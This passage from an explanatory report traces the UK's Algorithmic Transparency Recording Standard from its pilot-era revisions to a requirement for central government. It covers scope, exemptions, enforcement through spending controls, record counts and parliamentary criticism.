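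Public Law Project got part of what it wanted. The instructions for the new detailed description mention the "main rules and criteria" of an algorithm, but the field is optional and belongs to Tier 2, not to the part written for the general public. The instructions for the Tier 1 description and the loose wording on system architecture stayed the same, and officials did not add a requirement for a working copy.

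The appeals field, by contrast, was compulsory in the first version but became optional in the October draft, to be completed "where applicable". The CDEI did not mention this in its post, though it linked to a separate summary of all the changes. Officials probably made the field optional because the question made little sense for some tools. The Information Commissioner's team, for example, had answered that no decision was taking place. But the change also lets a team with a consequential tool leave the field blank. Officials could have kept it compulsory and accepted a short explanation from teams to which it did not apply.

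### The January 2023 version and its guidance

The government published the revised form on GOV.UK in January 2023 as *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1*. The form had changed little during the comment period on GitHub. It has the same 49 fields as the October draft, and the appeals field is still optional. Officials made dataset names compulsory again and left the system architecture field marked as neither compulsory nor optional.

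The first official guidance, *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), came out on 5 January. Officials had drafted it because pilot teams wanted more help, and had shared it on GitHub with the form the previous October. UKAuthority's *CDDO and CDEI update Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2023) reported that the guidance explained how to prepare a record, complete the two tiers, and upload and update the result. According to Zilka and colleagues, it also included answers to common questions and examples showing how much to write, which dealt with one of the most common complaints from both the pilot teams and the police.

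Under the new guidance, teams should start filling in the form as early as possible during development, but the government would expect them to publish it only when they piloted or deployed the tool. This suited the interviewees who did not want to disclose experiments. It also left no public role for a Standard-Lite, which the researchers had proposed so that people could learn about new tools early. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police would not have been expected to publish the DARAT record when they did, because the tool was still in development. That record contained the longest list of risks in the pilot and appeared while the forces could still act on criticism.

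Police interviewees had wanted exemptions for sensitive work. Public Law Project, a charity, accepted some limits on publication but wanted the public always to know that a tool existed. It also wanted the operator of the standard, not the body using the tool, to decide what to withhold, with a possible review by the Information Commissioner. One officer's experience supports giving the operator that decision, because some forces already applied freedom of information exemptions more strictly than others, and the officer expected the same to happen with the standard. The guidance described cases in which a body should not publish a record, for reasons such as security, intellectual property or the risk of manipulation.

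The government's answers on who should fill in the form and which tools it covers are harder to date. In a later edition of its *Guidance for Public Sector Bodies*, revised in 2024 or after, officials advise each body to appoint a lead who gathers information from technical staff, users and suppliers. They estimate that writing a record takes three to five hours, but this excludes gathering the information, which may take longer. The scope in this edition depends on a tool's influence and public effect, or on its direct contact with the public, and no longer includes the technical conditions that Public Law Project and the police researchers had criticised. Officials also ask teams without an appeals process to explain why, which partly makes up for making the appeals field optional.

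The provisions for updating records remained weak. The new date fields let a reader see when a team last changed a record, but not what it changed, and the form has no place for earlier versions. Officials promised to review the standard every six months. Public Law Project had suggested the same interval for updating records, but neither version of the form set such a deadline. The Related Links team liked the form and had written that it looked forward to keeping its record up to date, yet it let the entry for stage of use go out of date.

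The largest criticism the government left unaddressed in January 2023 was that public bodies had no legal duty to use the form. The Data Standards Authority, which recommends standards for government data projects, endorsed it, but public bodies could still ignore it. Zilka and colleagues made a reasonable case for waiting. They argued that forcing people to use an untested process could frustrate them, and that reluctant teams might then disclose as little as possible. They thought compulsion might become reasonable later, at least for high-risk or contentious tools such as facial recognition. Public Law Project would reply that reluctant bodies disclose even less when the form is voluntary. The pilot could not settle this because it included only teams that had agreed to take part.

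The police researchers also called for interviews with people who might read the records, including campaigners, lawyers and people affected by police tools. They planned to begin this work themselves. They wanted to know whether a record helps a reader judge if a tool is lawful, which nobody had tested. In October 2022 officials said they would start studying users' needs in the coming weeks, to help decide how to publish the records and make them accessible. By 2023, according to Aston and Durkee, officials were building a searchable online collection.

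## From a voluntary form to a requirement for central government

Publication stalled after October 2022. According to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), there were 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. That leaves six older records, the same number the pilot had produced.

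Public bodies had tools they could have written about. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, surveyed 87 government bodies for a report in March 2024. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the MPs who examine that spending, 37% of the bodies surveyed (about 32) had already deployed AI, and 70% were piloting or planning it. Some of these tools would have been too minor to need a record, but the auditors also found that public bodies did not widely use the standard.

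Ministers did not want to solve this with a law. After the government published a white paper on AI regulation in March 2023, a member of the House of Lords asked about the case for a statutory duty of transparency. In a reply republished by the website Parallel Parliament, the government called the standard "maturing" and still evolving. This is a good reason not to fix the form's 49 fields in statute, but a weaker reason not to legislate at all, since Parliament could have created the duty and let officials revise the form.

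The government decided to require all departments to use the standard, but without passing a law. It announced this on 6 February 2024 in its response to the consultation on the white paper, and said it intended to extend the requirement to the wider public sector over time. A month later the CDDO and the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (formerly the CDEI) opened a new repository on GOV.UK, where readers can filter records by organisation, sector, geography and type of model. The two units' *Getting ready for adoption at scale* (2024) also invited teams to join "cohorts" that would write records together over about nine weeks, with workshops and feedback from officials. This kept some of the help that pilot teams had received, which Sanchez-Graells had expected to disappear as numbers grew.

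In May 2024, officials were working with the 16 largest ministerial departments and HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, to list their tools and draft first records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The government published its detailed rules on scope and exemptions on 17 December, ten months after announcing the requirement.

### Which bodies and tools it covers

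The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to every ministerial and non-ministerial department, and to arm's-length bodies that provide public or frontline services or routinely deal with the public, such as HM Land Registry. It excludes bodies that do neither, such as the National Infrastructure Commission, and any organisation that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover. The 17 large departments formed the first phase, and the other departments and arm's-length bodies form a second.

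The standard is still only a recommendation for councils and police forces, so four of the nine pilot teams, Bristol City Council and the three police teams, fall outside the requirement. In September 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) disclosed that the only police submissions were the two from the pilot, explaining that policing is operationally independent of government. It added that all chief constables had signed a covenant on using AI that adopts many of the standard's features. When the Government Digital Service broke down its most recent batch of records in May 2025, it mentioned no later police records. In that batch, 26 records came from departments and arm's-length bodies, and 10 from devolved administrations and local government.

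A covered body must publish a record for any algorithmic tool that meets either of two conditions:

- it has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect;
- it interacts directly with the general public.

The policy defines significant influence much as the CDEI's 2020 review did, but its public effect test is broader than the review's "significant decisions". A process meets this test if it affects members of the public, whatever their nationality or location. Models that inform general policy are normally exempt, because they do not influence decisions about particular people or organisations.

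The same software can be in or out of scope depending on its use. A program that turns handwriting into text needs no record if a department uses it to digitise an archive. It may need one if the department uses it to read application forms, because applicants with unusual handwriting could lose out. A tool that summarises responses to a public consultation is covered, but a civil servant's use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting isn't. The policy also gives QCovid's role in the shielding list as an example of a covered use.

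One exempt example, a tool that decides whether two records belong to the same person, is harder to defend. Officials put it out of scope when a body uses it to clean up a database, because it makes no significant decision. But if the tool merges two people's records by mistake and staff later rely on the result, the mistake could affect both people. A department would notice that it might need a transparency record only if it considered those later uses.

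### Who is responsible and when they publish

In the pilot, each team chose its own tool, and nobody had to look for others. The teams asked who should fill in the form and at what point in a tool's life. According to the government's *Guidance for Public Sector Bodies*, each department now has a named single point of contact, who finds the tools covered by the standard and makes sure teams complete the records. This person coordinates the work but does not write every record.

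The guidance was inconsistent about when to publish. Teams were supposed to publish a record when they piloted or deployed a tool, but only tools in production would appear in the repository. The December 2024 policy resolved this by requiring records for tools in a pilot or in production. Teams may also publish earlier, whereas under the guidance officials would have kept early records internal. Projects like DARAT can therefore publish records again, although few teams are likely to volunteer.

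When a body retires a tool that has a record, it must submit an update marking the tool as "Retired". This rule addresses the problem with the food inspection record, which still described an abandoned trial as planned. But it depends on the team remembering to send the update, and people may have moved to other work by the time a tool closes.

### What a body may withhold

The rules on secrecy borrow from the Freedom of Information Act. Officials ask a public body to imagine that it has written a full internal record of the tool and someone has requested a copy under the Act. If the body would release the whole record, it should publish all of it. If it would black out some passages, it should remove them or make them less specific. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it should publish nothing, though officials expect this to be rare.

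In most cases, officials recommend keeping the field but giving less detail. For example, a team might describe the kind of data a fraud detection tool uses without naming each source. If a team withholds a whole field, officials recommend marking it "EXEMPT" and giving a general reason.

Some of the Act's exemptions do not apply to these records. A body cannot refuse to publish on grounds of cost, since it has to write only one record for each tool. Officials also warn against claiming commercial confidentiality too freely, and argue that companies selling tools that affect the public should accept this level of openness. They want departments to tell suppliers this when inviting bids.

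The comparison with freedom of information does not hold when a body withholds information. A person whose request is refused knows about the refusal and can complain to the Information Commissioner. Someone browsing the repository does not know which records are missing, and the policy provides no similar way to challenge an omission. Public Law Project wanted the operator of the standard to decide what to withhold, but the policy leaves that decision mainly to the body that uses the tool.

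### How the government enforces it

The requirement has no statutory basis. The government relies on its controls over digital spending, according to an answer by Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, on 24 February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). A team that requests a budget for a covered tool must commit to publishing a record before it receives the money.

This gives officials leverage over new projects, but it has gaps. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), which contains the government's reply to the Public Accounts Committee, explains that officials check for compliance when digital spending is above a threshold and carries an "AI" label. The check could miss a cheap tool, one that a department had already paid for, or a conventional statistical model, such as the one behind QCovid, that nobody had labelled as AI. Promising to publish a record is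 also easier than finishing one, and the government's current instructions, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, require a team either to publish or to "show how you plan to publish".

### How many records there are

| Date | Published records | Average added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 6 | |
| January 2025 | 33 | 1 |
| May 2025 | 59 | about 7 |
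| 23 November 2026 | 157 | about 5 |

The January 2025 figure comes from the Public Accounts Committee, which questioned DSIT officials on 30 January. The officials agreed that there should be more records, and said that the pace had picked up and should keep increasing over the coming year. It did so for the first few months. After May 2025 the average fell slightly, but it stayed far above the rate of the voluntary years.

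Other counts are harder to reconcile. In November 2025 a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) gave the number of records as over 36, well below the total from six months earlier. The 26 central and 10 local records that the Government Digital Service had described in May also add up to 36, so the minister may have given the size of that batch as the total. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an undated collection made outside government, contains 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each. DSIT and the Department for Work and Pensions published the most.

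These figures don't measure how complete the collection is, because nobody has published the number of tools that ought to have a record. In June 2025 the government aimed to publish records by the end of the year for all the covered tools that departments had identified by March. The target left out arm's-length bodies and any tool that a department had overlooked, so the government could meet it without knowing how many tools were missing from the collection.

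### The government's case and its critics

Officials argue, as they did at the launch, that openness supports public trust and helps catch problems early. They also expect records to spread good ideas, help senior managers take responsibility for tools and save work on freedom of information requests. The Government Digital Service calls the standard "internationally renowned as best practice".

Some of the newer records support part of this case because they cover live tools that affect people's money or livelihoods, of which the pilot had few examples. One describes how the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero issues rebates on energy bills without an application. Another covers a risk rating that the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency uses to decide which vehicle-testing garages to visit, and a third, from Camden Council, covers a tool that identifies tenants falling behind on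 rent. Other newer records, such as the Met Office's record of its weather-forecasting supercomputer, reveal less about decisions.

Officials have also kept revising the form. Version 4, released in May 2025, separates the data that developers use to build a model from the data the model handles in operation. This matters for departments that buy a ready-made language model, because they may know little about the training data but should know what their own staff or users enter.

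The Public Accounts Committee was less satisfied, concluding in March 2025 that slow progress on transparency and on standards for AI was jeopardising public trust. It asked DSIT to report within six months on how well departments were complying. DSIT's most senior civil servant, Sarah Munby, had already told the committee that "there's more to do on transparency", as Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed* reported.

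More records would address only part of the committee's concern, because its members also asked how citizens could challenge decisions made with AI. DSIT referred them to a data bill then before Parliament, because the standard gives nobody a right to an explanation or appeal. Public Law Project's October 2024 report on transparency in five jurisdictions prompted an MP to ask whether public bodies should have to explain each decision to the person concerned. In the reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the minister Feryal Clark pointed to the records that departments were drafting. But a record describes how a tool works in general, so a person refused a benefit would still need to know which facts about them led to the refusal.

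*Algorithmic transparency and accountability*, an independent review for the Open Government Partnership, judged a related government commitment to be complete but with "No Notable Results" so far. The commitment included mapping the existing legal requirements for appeals against decisions made with algorithms. Officials did this, then decided it was too soon to build appeals into the standard while it was still being piloted.

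Researchers who compared public registers in 2026 identified a more basic weakness, that UK bodies declare their own tools and nobody outside reviews what they write. The standard's own team comments on drafts, which may catch vague or incomplete answers. But that team works for the government and also has to persuade departments to publish. It would also struggle to notice omissions like those in the food inspection record. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024) had earlier compared repositories in Chile, the EU and the UK, but colleagues from all three collaborated on it.

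The government told the committee that in summer 2025 it would start evaluating its central claim, that the records strengthen public trust. The Government Digital Service's aims for the following year also included finding out whether the records "achieve what we set out to do originally". By then the standard was more than three years old, and departments had been subject to the requirement for over a year.

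### Records of tools and an inventory of models

Ministers have sometimes cited the standard when asked about something else. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether DSIT kept a register of AI systems across government, Murray pointed to the published records, according to Parallel Parliament. Eleven days later, in his answer on enforcement, he acknowledged that there is no single mandatory system for counting every AI tool in use. In November 2026 a minister confirmed in an answer that the government does not centrally track the models it uses either. The Cabinet Office is planning a repository.

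Each public record describes one tool in one setting, including its purpose, its role in a decision and its risks. An inventory of models would instead list models, such as a particular version of a commercial language model, and show where departments use them. Departments can use the same model to run a chatbot, summarise consultation responses and help hundreds of civil servants with meeting notes. The first two uses would need separate records and the third would need none. A single tool may also combine several models, and some tools covered by the standard contain no AI.

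The two lists also help with different problems. If a supplier withdrew a model or a researcher found a serious flaw in it, officials with an inventory could find every affected department. With only the records, they would have to search 157 descriptions written by different teams, and would miss the internal uses that need no record. A benefit claimant who wanted to question a decision would learn little from the model's name, and would need to know how the department used the model and who was responsible for checking the result.
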